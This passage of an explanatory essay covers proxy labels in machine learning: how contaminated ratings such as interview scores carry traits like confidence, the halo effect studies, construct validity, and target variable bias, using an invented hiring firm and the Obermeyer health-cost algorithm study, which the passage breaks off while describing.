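# Proxy labels: what models and clusters learn when a rating stands in for the trait you want

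## What a proxy label is and how it can be wrong

A proxy label is a recorded measurement that stands in for a trait or outcome nobody recorded, and that someone then uses to train or evaluate a model. Take a firm that wants to predict which applicants will be competent at a job. It has never measured competence. It does have a few thousand past interviews, and after each one the interviewer scored the applicant's competence from 1 to 10. So the firm trains a model on those scores and calls the output "predicted competence". (The firm is invented, and so are its numbers.)

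Competence is the *intended target* (T) here, the trait the firm wants to measure. The interviewer's score is the *proxy label*. Suppose interviewers tend to give higher scores to applicants who speak confidently, perhaps because of the halo effect, in which one salient trait or an overall impression shifts the ratings of other traits. Confidence is then an *unintended trait* (U), which influences the score although the firm did not set out to measure it. A score that depends on both T and U is a *contaminated rating*. The *features* are the inputs the model uses to make its prediction, such as years of experience, a test result or the transcript of a recorded answer.

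Confidence is only "unintended" relative to the firm's purpose. A firm that hires auctioneers might reasonably count it as part of competence.

### What the algorithms receive and return

In supervised learning, an algorithm takes past cases, each with features and a label, and produces a rule that predicts the label from the features. Anglin (2025), in *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning*, describes the usual procedure for automatic essay grading. Human graders score a batch of essays. Researchers randomly split the scored essays into a training set and a testing set, fit the model to the training set, and compare its predictions with the human scores in the testing set. Fitting means adjusting the rule until its predictions are as close as possible to the labels. At the firm, the labels are interviewers' scores, so the model is fitted to match those scores and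 reflects competence only as far as they do.

A clustering algorithm receives features without labels and groups similar cases together. If the firm fed in each applicant's scores on eight interview questions, it might get back three groups, arbitrarily numbered 1 to 3. Somebody at the firm then sees that group 2 has high scores and names it "strong candidates". The ratings are now features instead of labels, but they are contaminated in the same way, and the firm is using the group's name to make the same claim it made before with the label.

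### Random and systematic error

The error in a label is the difference between the label and the target. What matters most about an error is whether it is related to anything. *Random error* is unrelated to the target, the features and other traits. *Systematic error* varies with some trait or group. One can write the firm's rating as

rating = T + b·U + e

where b is the number of points that a unit of confidence adds and e is random error. The table gives six applicants two alternative ratings. Rating A has only random error. Rating B has only systematic error: interviewers add a point for a confident manner and take one off for a reserved manner (U is +1 or −1, and b is 1). The competence column is the one the firm would never see.

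| Applicant | Manner | Competence (T) | Random error | Rating A | Systematic error | Rating B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | confident | 4 | +2 | 6 | +1 | 5 |
| Ben | confident | 6 | −1 | 5 | +1 | 7 |
| Chloe | confident | 8 | −1 | 7 | +1 | 9 |
| Dev | reserved | 4 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Eva | reserved | 6 | +1 | 7 | −1 | 5 |
| Femi | reserved | 8 | +1 | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| **Mean, confident** | | 6 | 0 | 6 | +1 | 7 |
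| **Mean, reserved** | | 6 | 0 | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The two groups are equally competent. Rating A is badly wrong for individuals (Dev loses two points), but both groups still get their correct mean of 6. Rating B puts the confident group two points ahead. The errors in A cancel exactly because the example was built that way. In real data they cancel approximately, and more closely as cases accumulate. Adding interviewers also reduces random error. If their errors are independent, the average of sixteen scores has a quarter of the random spread of a single score. But if all sixteen interviewers add a one-point bonus for confidence, the average still includes the full point.

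Rating B also looks better by most ordinary standards. Its errors average 1 point against A's 1.33, and its correlation with competence is 0.85 against A's 0.76. But B also has a correlation of 0.52 with confidence, which A lacks, and confidence is unrelated to competence in these six people. A model can learn that pattern if the features carry any trace of confidence. Systematic error of this kind in a model's training labels is usually called *label bias*.

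Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split labelling error into a part that belongs to the item, a part that belongs to the person labelling it, and a momentary part such as fatigue. They applied this model to 500 sentence pairs, for which four annotators had each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Errors varied most from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between trials (0.22). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, but this figure is partly circular because the researchers derived their marker of ambiguity from the annotations themselves. If interviewers share a preference for confident applicants, the resulting error would belong to the item-level part, since it attaches to the applicant whoever does the scoring, and adding more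 interviewers would not average it out.

Chew and colleagues cite work in which unsystematic label errors still biased the models trained on them. This can happen when a label has a ceiling. On a pass/fail label, a mistake on a true pass can only lower the rating, so the error depends on the target even if it looks random.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the firm's difficulty long before anyone trained a model on ratings, because most of what they test for can't be observed directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains construct validity, an idea that a committee of the American Psychological Association had recently introduced. The paper defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure reflects the trait it is said to measure.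 Researchers need to examine it whenever no available criterion is good enough to show by itself whether the measure reflects that trait.

Cronbach and Meehl give an example of a flawed standard that is similar to the firm's. A researcher wants to know whether counting the dots in a figure on a drawing test indicates "compulsive rigidity", and uses psychiatrists' ratings of rigidity as the standard. One patient never counts dots, yet the psychiatrist rates him as rigid. Asked why, the psychiatrist recalls that the man was easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl see no reason to treat straightening a blotter as better evidence of rigidity than counting dots. The rating is another imperfect sample of the trait, and it became "the criterion" only because someone called it that.

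They also argued that validity comes in degrees, and showed how to put rough bounds on it. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that plausibly calls for creativity, then tentatively at least 36 per cent is relevant. The relevant share is therefore between 36 and 84 per cent, which is a wide range but more than most people who use a proxy label could give.

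Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished two kinds of evidence for validity. *Convergent validity* is agreement between different measures of the same trait. If the interview scores reflect competence, for example, they should agree with the results of a trial task. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that a measure does not mainly capture a different trait, and researchers check for it far less often. Rating B in the table would easily pass the convergent check but do poorly on the discriminant one.

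The standard example of a test that failed this way is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its vocabulary-type subtest, which asked people to recognise mental states, correlated 0.47 with an ordinary vocabulary test from a mental alertness battery, but only 0.23 and 0.31 with two other subtests of social intelligence. These correlations make it hard to claim that the test had found social intelligence as a separate trait.

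Campbell and Fiske also separated reliability, which is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by very similar methods, from validity, which requires agreement between very different methods. If two of the firm's interviewers both favour confident applicants, their scores will agree. That agreement shows that the score is repeatable, but the score may still measure confidence rather than the trait the firm wants.

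### Two measures with one name

The firm wants to predict competence, and its interview form has a box marked "competence". The shared word is easy to mistake for evidence that the box measures the trait. Psychologists call this mistake the *jingle fallacy*, which is taking two measures to be the same because they have the same name. Edward Thorndike warned of it in 1904. In 1927, Truman Kelley added the reverse mistake, the *jangle fallacy*, which is taking two measures to be different because their names differ. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* illustrates the jangle fallacy with "grit" and "conscientiousness".

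Different tests often share a name. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* counts 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale" in one American Psychological Association database, and 11 called "self-efficacy scale". Tests that share a label can also give quite different results. Lee, Godwin and colleagues (2024), in *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading*, looked at two widely used tests of reading comprehension. In their earlier studies of skilled adult readers, scores on the two had correlated at only 0.21 and 0.15. One of the tests had low reliability, which pulls the correlation down, so these figures probably overstate the difference. But the tests also differ in content: one uses only non-fiction, read silently, while the other mixes fiction, non-fiction and single sentences, and has people read some of it aloud to an examiner. On the non-fiction test, college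 students who had not read the passages still answered 44 to 47 per cent of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 20 per cent, so part of the score reflects general knowledge.

Two people can use the same word for different traits. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another who also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it does not.

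Machine learning has its own version, in which a convenient quantity simply acquires the name of a trait. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, criticise researchers who measure the "novelty" of a document by its distance from earlier ones, after a language model has turned each text into a list of numbers. Suppose, generously, that some of those numbers encode concepts (c) and the rest encode nuisances such as topic and style (z). The squared distance between documents i and j is then

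‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

and a large total can come from a new idea or from a change of jargon. The distance alone cannot settle which.

The jangle fallacy can mislead the firm too. If the interview form also has boxes for "leadership" and "potential", three high scores may look like three pieces of evidence when they record a single impression. The jingle fallacy is more dangerous for anyone choosing a label, but psychologists have paid it less attention. One reason, *Beyond redundancy* suggests, is that standard statistical tools detect redundant measures fairly easily but are less help when one name covers several things.

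### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal the gap

Model builders test a model on cases they kept out of training. As Anglin explains, a flexible enough model can reduce its error on the training cases to zero by fitting their quirks, without finding any pattern that holds elsewhere. Testing on held-out cases reveals this problem. So the firm sets aside 500 interviews, finds that the model's predictions are close to the interviewers' scores, and reports high accuracy.

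But the held-out scores came from the same interviewers. Accuracy is calculated by comparing the model's predictions with those ratings, not with competence itself. Suppose two firms have identical features and identical ratings, but the ratings match competence exactly at the first firm and include a large bonus for confidence at the second. The same model would have the same held-out accuracy at both, so you couldn't tell from the accuracy which firm you were looking at.

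Testing against a proxy label can also favour the wrong model. If the six applicants are the held-out set and rating B is the label, a model that reproduces the ratings has zero error, even though it misjudges every applicant's competence by one point. A model that predicts competence perfectly has an average error of one point, so the firm would discard it. With rating A as the label, the perfect model's average error would rise to 1.33 points. A larger test set or a better algorithm would not fix this. Anglin similarly notes that a "true positive" is a case where the model agrees with the recorded label, which may itself be flawed.

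To learn anything about the gap, the firm needs information from outside the ratings. The most direct kind is a *reference measure*, a better and usually more expensive measurement of the intended target that is available for only some cases. For example, the firm could use a week of supervised work by 100 of the applicants.

### Two problems that resemble this one

A model can also go wrong when its labels are correct. In 2016 Wu and Zhang claimed to have trained a model that inferred criminality from photographs of faces. Anglin recounts that critics later pointed out a difference in where the photographs came from. Those of non-criminals came from personal and professional websites, where people tend to smile, and those of criminals came from formal identification sources, where they mostly don't. The classifier had learned to detect smiles, which happened to go with the label in that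 collection of pictures. A criminal record is arguably itself a proxy for criminality, but the smiles would have spoiled the result even if every label had been right. Anglin treats this and contaminated measures as one kind of threat, since in both a second trait gets mixed up with the first. The distinction is useful in practice because new data affects them differently. The smile classifier's accuracy should collapse if both groups are photographed in the same way, whereas the firm's model will do as well as ever on new applicants interviewed by the same interviewers.

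The other problem is a sample that does not represent the population the model will be used on. The firm's records cover only people it chose to interview, perhaps mostly graduates applying to the head office, and the link between experience and competence may be quite different among warehouse applicants. Liu and Cohen, cited by Anglin, developed automated measures of effective teaching from fourth- and fifth-grade English lessons, and cautioned that classroom talk may look different in mathematics or in the early grades. Collecting labelled cases from the right population solves this problem, but it does not correct the labels. Even if the firm interviewed a perfectly representative thousand applicants, its interviewers would still add their point for confidence.

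## How a subjective rating comes to carry other traits

Interviewers asked to rate competence may add a point for confidence without knowing it. Confidence can affect the score through the halo effect, a stereotype, the interviewer's liking for the applicant, or the form itself and the way people fill it in. The score will also correlate with confidence, without any mistake by the interviewer, if confident people really are somewhat more competent. A larger panel of interviewers fixes only some of these problems, so it helps to know which one the firm has.

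### Thorndike's officers and cadets

Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). Some of his evidence came from the army, where superiors rated officers under a plan that Walter Dill Scott had devised. Raters had to score physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character separately, with strict instructions to estimate each one independently.

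The raters did not manage this. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. For three other raters, physique correlated on average 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike called the correlations "too high and too even". The evenness is more telling, because one would expect a cadet's intelligence to be much more closely related to his leadership than to his physique, yet for the first judge the two correlations differ by only 0.07. That pattern would arise if a judge's general feeling that a man was good or inferior influenced every rating.

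It is harder to establish that the correlations are "too high", because that depends on how strongly the traits are related in real cadets. Eight judges' ratings of general ability as an officer correlated 0.67 on average with their ratings of flying ability. That looks like halo, since flying is a specialised skill, but the better officers may also have trained harder and flown better.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, argued that none of the correlational research could show even that the halo effect exists, because people with pleasant personalities might really be better-looking on average. They also described a less obvious way for ratings of personality and looks to correlate without a halo effect. Suppose a football player likes hearty men and finds brawny men handsome, while a drama student likes witty men and finds lean men handsome. If hearty men tend to be brawny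 and witty men lean, each student's ratings of likability will correlate with his ratings of looks, although neither rating has influenced the other.

### One instructor, warm and cold

Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. He was friendly and respectful towards students in one interview, and cold and distrustful in the other, where he explained that he set weekly quizzes because students could not be trusted to do the reading. Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan watched one of the seven-minute interviews, said how much they would like him as a teacher, and rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating".

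Students who saw the warm version rated their liking for him at an average of 5.48 on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.18 for those who saw the cold version. Most of the warm group found his appearance appealing, while most of the cold group found it irritating. About half of the warm group found his accent appealing, but very few of the cold group did. If the groups were equal in size, the reported test statistics correspond to gaps of about 0.9 standard deviations for appearance and 0.7 each for mannerisms and accent.

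He might have smiled more when he was playing the warm part. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in each. Without sound, the students could not compare his accent, which he may have softened in the warm version.

The students did not realize this had happened. When the researchers asked 34 of them whether their liking for the instructor had affected the other ratings, most said it had not. Another 56 answered the reverse question, and those who had seen the cold version thought his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. This was roughly backwards, since the experimenters had manipulated his warmth. The firm therefore cannot find out by asking its interviewers whether confidence sways them.

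Nisbett and Wilson also separated a weak form of the halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, raters use what they know about a person to guess what they don't. In the strong form, the overall impression changes their judgement of something they can observe directly, such as a face or an accent. They cite a study by Landy and Sigall in which male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. So the firm would still have this problem if its interviewers marked a written exercise, unless they marked it without knowing who wrote it.

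### The same face with and without a beauty filter

In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of a far larger set of people. They applied a popular beauty filter to photographs of 462 faces, balanced for gender and varied in age and ethnicity. Then 2,748 people each rated ten photographs, half of them filtered, on seven-point scales for attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness. Nearly every photograph had at least 25 raters, and the researchers used the median rating.

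Among the original photographs, more attractive people received higher ratings for intelligence. That correlation alone has the same weaknesses as Thorndike's, since the attractive people might have been more intelligent, healthier, or better educated. The filter rules this out because both versions of a photograph show the same person, with the same actual intelligence, so a consistent difference in the ratings must come from the change to the picture. The researchers randomly assigned which version each rater saw. No one rated both versions of the same person, and the researchers did not tell the raters that some faces had been filtered, so they had little opportunity to guess the purpose and answer accordingly.

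The filter raised the median attractiveness score of 96 per cent of the faces and lowered none. The typical increase was one point, and the mean about 1.4. The other four ratings also rose. The table gives the figures from the straight line that Gulati and colleagues fitted to each trait, and the approximate average rise calculated from each line.

| Trait rated | Extra points per point of attractiveness, original photos | Correlation with attractiveness, original photos | Average rise after the filter | Extra points per point of attractiveness, filtered photos |
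|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Sociability | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| Happiness | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

The filter raised intelligence ratings by half a point, which is a lot for a phone app, but it changed more than attractiveness. It made people look nearly six years younger on average and more feminine, especially the women. The experiment therefore shows that altering the picture raised the ratings. Attractiveness is the most likely reason, but perhaps not the only one. The raters also saw only a photograph and were told to follow their gut feeling, so this is the weak form of the halo effect. An interviewer who has talked to someone for an hour may be less easily swayed by looks.

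The last column shows that attractiveness made less difference to intelligence ratings once everybody had been "beautified". Gulati and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that extra attractiveness adds little beyond a certain level, and suggest that filters might therefore mitigate the halo effect. "Mitigate" seems too generous, because the filters raised almost everybody's score for reasons unrelated to the trait being rated. The result does show that contamination need not be linear, so a model that uses a single number for "points per unit of confidence" may correct too much for some applicants and too little for others.

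### Stereotypes and liking

A rater's expectations can also affect a rating. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who had been led to believe that a lecturer was warm rated him as a more effective teacher, more humorous and less irritable than did students who believed he was cold. The researchers also told half of each group that he was a professor of physical education and the other half that he taught social psychology, but this made no difference to the ratings. This suggests that the firm should test for particular stereotypes rather than assume that every group label matters.

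In the beauty-filter study, both men and women rated women's faces as more attractive than men's. In a statistical model that controlled for attractiveness, women's faces were also rated as less intelligent, and this gap was wider after the filter. The instructions had asked raters to compare each person with others of the same race and gender, which ought to have prevented such a gap. However, the median intelligence scores of filtered men's and women's faces did not differ significantly, so the result depends on how one analyses the ratings.

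Liking is a little different because it can depend on the judge's relationship with the person being rated as well as on that person. *Procedures in employment psychology* cites early findings that judges rate their friends higher than other people and that supervisors rate long-serving employees higher than new ones. One explanation for the second finding is that supervisors do not want to admit that employees have not improved after years under their direction. Using several judges will partly cancel favouritism towards friends, since judges have different friends, but it will not cancel the preference for long service if most supervisors share it. A model can also learn this preference easily, since the firm's records show how long everybody has worked there.

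### A shared form or method

Two scores can correlate because they came from the same questionnaire or rater, even if the traits are unrelated. Psychologists call variance that comes from the measurement method rather than the trait *common-method variance*.

Suppose competence and punctuality are unrelated, and each applicant's interviewer scores both on one form. Some interviewers are generous and use the top of every scale, and others are strict. If this generosity accounts for 30 per cent of the variance in each score, the two scores will correlate 0.30, entirely because of differences between interviewers. Using the same method for both scores can also lower their correlation, for instance if a high mark is unfavourable on one of the questions. Researchers disagree about how widespread the problem is, and its size seems to depend on the traits as well as the method.

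Some interviewers score more generously than others, and a panel evens this out. When each applicant has only one interviewer, the effect depends on how the firm assigns them. If it assigns them at random, generosity is another source of random error in the competence label. But if one generous interviewer sees every applicant to the Leeds office, those applicants' scores will be inflated, and a model given each applicant's office can learn that error. All the interviewers use the same form, so if most of its questions reward a fluent spoken answer, all their scores will favour fluent speakers.

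### When the traits really do go together

Now suppose that each interviewer's score exactly equals the applicant's competence. If competence and confidence correlate 0.3 among applicants, the scores will also correlate 0.3 with confidence, even though they contain no error. A model whose features measure confidence but provide little direct information about competence will therefore predict higher scores for confident applicants, much as it would after training on a contaminated rating.

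Such a model gives confident people an advantage that is correct on average, whereas a contaminated rating makes that advantage too large. The difference matters to a firm that only wants good average predictions. It helps a reserved but very competent applicant less, because her score is lowered for being reserved in either case. The advantage also stays correct only as long as the correlation between confidence and competence holds. If applicants start paying for coaching in how to sound confident, confidence will become a poorer guide to competence, but the model will still give confident applicants higher scores.

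### The rating equation

To put numbers on all this, take a fuller version of the firm's rating:

rating = 0.6T + 0.5U + e

Competence (T) and confidence (U) each have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The random error e has a variance of 0.21 and is independent from one interviewer to the next. For simplicity, every interviewer gives competence and confidence the same weights. The rating then also has a variance of 1:

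0.6² + 0.5² + 2(0.6)(0.5)(0.3) + 0.21 = 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.18 + 0.21 = 1

Because all the variances are 1, the rating's correlation with competence is 0.6 + 0.5(0.3) = 0.75, and its correlation with confidence is 0.5 + 0.6(0.3) = 0.68. The rating therefore tracks confidence nearly as well as competence, even though most people would be pleased with a label that correlates 0.75 with the trait they want.

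### How much of the correlation is error?

If the interviewers are reacting to confidence as the equation describes, that reaction accounts for 0.50 of the 0.68. The other 0.18 arises because confident people are slightly more competent and the interviewers rightly reward competence. Psychologists call the first part illusory halo and the second true halo.

The ratings alone are not enough to work out how to divide the total. Interviewers at a second firm might ignore confidence completely, but competence and confidence might correlate 0.77 among its applicants. With suitable weights, its ratings would also correlate 0.68 with confidence, and its interviewers would agree with one another as much as those at the first firm. Someone who had only the ratings and a perfect measure of confidence could not tell the two firms apart.

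For most of the twentieth century, researchers treated high correlations between rating scales as a sign of rater error. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), reviewing that literature, trace the idea to Thorndike and a few writers before him. They describe halo as a tendency to think of a person as generally good or inferior. This tendency would produce high correlations between supposedly different qualities, but such correlations can also have other causes. Later critics argued that almost every part of the traditional account was wrong or doubtful, including the assumptions that halo is common and that it does harm. They proposed that applied researchers stop using the usual halo indices as outcome measures, because those indices mix true and illusory halo.

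The critics are right about the indices, but experiments avoid the problem by holding the true trait fixed. For each point of attractiveness it added, the beauty filter raised ratings of intelligence by about 0.3 points and ratings of trustworthiness by about 0.2. In the original photographs, the differences between more and less attractive people were almost the same per point of attractiveness. If raters had been detecting real intelligence that happened to go with good looks, the differences between people should have been larger than the filter's effect. Illusory halo could therefore account for the whole relationship in judgements from a photograph. The comparison is crude because the filter also changed apparent age, and it doesn't show how much of the correlation is illusory when a supervisor rates someone after a year of working together.

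### What a larger panel can remove

The equation shows how much the firm could gain by averaging several interviewers. With *n* of them, the variance of the random error falls to 0.21/*n*, and the correlation between the average and competence is

0.75 / √(0.79 + 0.21/n)

where 0.79 is the variance of the part that all interviewers share, 0.6T + 0.5U. The last column below shows how the same interviewers would do if they ignored confidence and scored 0.6T + e.

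| Interviewers averaged | Correlation with competence | Correlation with confidence | Correlation with competence if they ignored confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Infinitely many | 0.84 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few interviewers, and going from ten to infinitely many adds about 0.01. Averaging also makes the score a better measure of confidence, because it removes random error from both correlations.

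The bottom row shows the maximum correlation, which more interviewing cannot raise. The shared error lowers the correlation only from 0.79 to 0.75 with one interviewer, but from 0.97 to 0.83 with ten. A firm that has spent heavily on reducing random error therefore has more to gain from reducing the shared error.

Confidence would still affect a large panel's average rating if interviewers differed in how strongly they reacted to it. If half of them gave it a weight of 0.8 and half a weight of 0.2, its weight in the average would be about 0.5. The effect would disappear only if some interviewers marked confident people down by as much as others marked them up.

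Choosing an interviewing method by how closely interviewers agree can favor the less accurate method. Two interviewers' scores correlate 0.79, which is the proportion of variance they share, and the averages of two separate panels of ten would correlate 0.97. If the interviewers stopped reacting to confidence, the correlation between two interviewers would fall from 0.79 to 0.63, but each score would become a slightly better measure of competence.

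### Dividing a label into parts

Real interviewers differ, although the equation assumes they are interchangeable. Chew and colleagues provide a framework for describing these differences. Besides errors from the item, the annotator and the moment, it allows for people who have different, stable ideas of the correct label. Its parts are listed below, with what each would mean in an interview.

| Part of the label | In the firm's interviews |
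|---|---|
| Shared truth about the item | The applicant's competence |
| The annotator's own interpretation of the item | One interviewer thinks competence includes tact, another does not |
| Difficulty of the item | The applicant gives vague answers that mislead everybody |
| Stable tendency of the annotator | An interviewer is careless, or always strict |
| Noise of the occasion | It is the last interview on a Friday |

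Estimating how much items and annotators each contribute to labelling errors requires several people to label the same items. Chew and colleagues code each label as an error or not, then fit a mixed-effects logistic regression in which the log-odds of an error depend on an adjustment for the item, one for the annotator and, where there are two labelling rounds, one for the round. The model estimates how widely each type of adjustment varies, rather than the exact value of each adjustment. If the item adjustments vary most, some items are hard for everyone.

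Whether errors vary more between items or between annotators depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Chew and colleagues compared each label with the consensus, items varied more than annotators did. Their four annotators also explained their labels, and two months later each judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. If an error means a label that its own author later rejected, the variation between items is close to zero (a standard deviation of 0.05) and the variation between annotators is large (1.19). The annotators mostly stood by their own readings of ambiguous sentences, even where others disagreed.

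In a third analysis, Chew and colleagues modelled whether each judge accepted each label. The standard deviation was 1.08 between judges, 0.97 between items and 0.48 between particular pairings of labeller and judge. They conclude that the disagreement mainly reflects stable differences between people rather than random noise around one truth. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because four people are very few for estimating how much people vary, and items mattered nearly as much as judges. They also caution that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or learned from the same guidelines, rather than because they share a valid reading.

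The framework would help the firm find careless interviewers or questions that people interpret differently. It would be much less useful for finding a preference that all the interviewers share. The first analysis treats the annotators' consensus as the truth, so an error they all make never shows up as an item-level error. If every interviewer rewards confidence, the consensus will include that preference, and a newcomer who ignores confidence will appear to be making mistakes. Such an analysis can explain where the 0.21 in the rating equation comes from, but it cannot divide the 0.79 between competence and confidence.

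## Stating the target and choosing the label

The firm cannot tell from the interview scores alone how much of each score reflects competence and how much reflects confidence. It has much more control before training, when it decides what to predict and which record to use as a proxy.

### A procedure for the firm

The firm should begin by writing its target in a sentence that does not mention the data, such as "How well would this applicant run a warehouse shift a year after starting, given the firm's usual training?" This specifies the job, the date and the conditions. "Predict the competence score" fails because it names a column in a spreadsheet, and "Predict competence" is too vague to help anyone choose between labels. Writing down the target may start an argument, since one manager may care more about whether people stay, but it is better to have that argument now than when the model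 is in use.

The firm should then list the possible labels, including ones it would have to pay for, and write down what besides the target trait affects each one.

| Candidate label | Causes other than competence | Who has one |
|---|---|---|
| Interview score | Confidence, liking, the interviewer's generosity | Everyone interviewed |
| Supervisor's rating after a year | Liking, length of service, extra training | People hired who stayed a year |
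| Promotion within three years | Vacancies, ambition, the manager's support | People hired who stayed long enough |
| Orders shipped per shift | Equipment, colleagues, time of year | People hired into the warehouse |
| Score for a supervised trial week | Nerves, luck with the tasks | Applicants the firm pays to do one |

Each row is a small causal diagram, in which arrows run from the causes to the label. The interview score, for example, looks like this:

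competence → interview score ← confidence, liking, generosity

The firm can't get these arrows from its records alone. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that many different causal models can produce the same data set, so researchers also need experiments and people who know the field. Asking the interviewers is not enough, because Nisbett and Wilson's students were mostly wrong about what had influenced them.

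Next, the firm marks every cause of the rating that is not part of the target and asks how much harm it could do. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives a criterion for a label that the target causes. The label is unbiased with respect to a group or trait if the two are unrelated among cases with the same value of the target. In the rating equation, where rating = 0.6T + 0.5U + e, the scores of equally competent applicants correlate 0.72 with confidence, so the label fails badly. If interviewers ignored confidence, the scores would still correlate 0.24 with it across all applicants, because confident people are slightly more competent, but the label would pass because the correlation would be zero among equally competent people.

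Some labels come before the target in the causal order. For example, the firm might use hours of relevant training as a label for later competence. Mhasawade and colleagues reverse the condition for such labels. Among people with the same hours of training, competence should be unrelated to confidence.

Finally, the firm should ask whether it can get a reference measure for some of the applicants, most obviously through a trial week. If it can afford 100 trials, it should choose the applicants at random, because trying out only the highest scorers would reveal little about the people the interviewers underrated.

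Published checklists tend to cover all this briefly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. That is the right question, but a team that has already chosen its label will probably answer yes.

### Five sources of target variable bias

Contamination is one of several ways a label can go wrong. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use "target variable bias" for any systematic difference between the outcome decision-makers care about and the label that stands in for it, and they distinguish five sources. The last column of the table below applies these to the supervisor's rating, which many people would consider a better label than the interview score.

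| Source | General example | With the supervisor's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | A court uses re-arrest to stand for reoffending | Supervisors mark up people they like |
| Intervention effects | Struggling students get tutoring and pass, so the records make them look low-risk | Weak starters get extra training and catch up |
| Selective labels | Courts can observe re-arrest only among defendants they release | The firm has no rating for anyone it rejected |
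| Selection bias | Courts denied bail more often to some groups, and models of re-arrest work less well for those groups | Most people hired were confident, so the firm has few ratings of reserved staff |
| Confounding | A doctor chooses a treatment using a test result that the model never receives and that also predicts recovery | A referee's phone call influenced the hiring decision and also predicts performance |

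Selective labels are easy to confuse with selection bias, which means that the people hired differ systematically from those rejected. If the firm hired by lottery, its labels would still be selective, because it would have no ratings for the losers. But the winners would resemble the losers, so a model could use the winners' ratings to learn about both groups.

If the decision does not influence a label, only measurement error can affect it. Interviewers score applicants before the firm decides whom to hire, so the hiring decision cannot distort their scores in the other four ways. The supervisor's rating is closer to the target, but all five kinds of error can affect it. The firm might reasonably prefer either label, depending on how strongly its interviewers react to confidence and how few applicants it hires.

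Guerdan and colleagues also divide the work into two models that people usually run together. The *measurement model* turns recorded information into an estimate of the target, and the *prediction model* learns to predict that estimate from the features. For the firm, the measurement model is usually one unspoken line:

estimated competence = interview score

Held-out data can test only the prediction model. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and machine decisions, all of which assume the proxy and the target are equivalent.

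Researchers can check the measurement model in several ways. They can train a model on one proxy and see how well its predictions match other plausible proxies. They can also run a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how large the label's error would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Finally, they can create data in which they know the true target, although the results then depend on the kind of error they chose to build in.

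The cheapest check is a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work by Chouldechova and others. You imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and consider what would still worry you about it. A perfect model of interview scores would predict exactly how the firm's interviewers would rate each candidate, including the bonus they give for confidence. The firm can deal with that worry before spending money on training.

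### Health cost as a label for health need

The best-documented case of a badly chosen label comes from American hospitals. Health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to identify patients for them. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people a year.

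*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used algorithms for identifying high-risk patients. The study used the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its care programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

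The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, and it excluded race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

Counting patients by race would not have revealed a problem. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those automatically identified, so the algorithm might even have seemed to favour them. Its accuracy on the label, cost, did not reveal a problem either. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5 per cent the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

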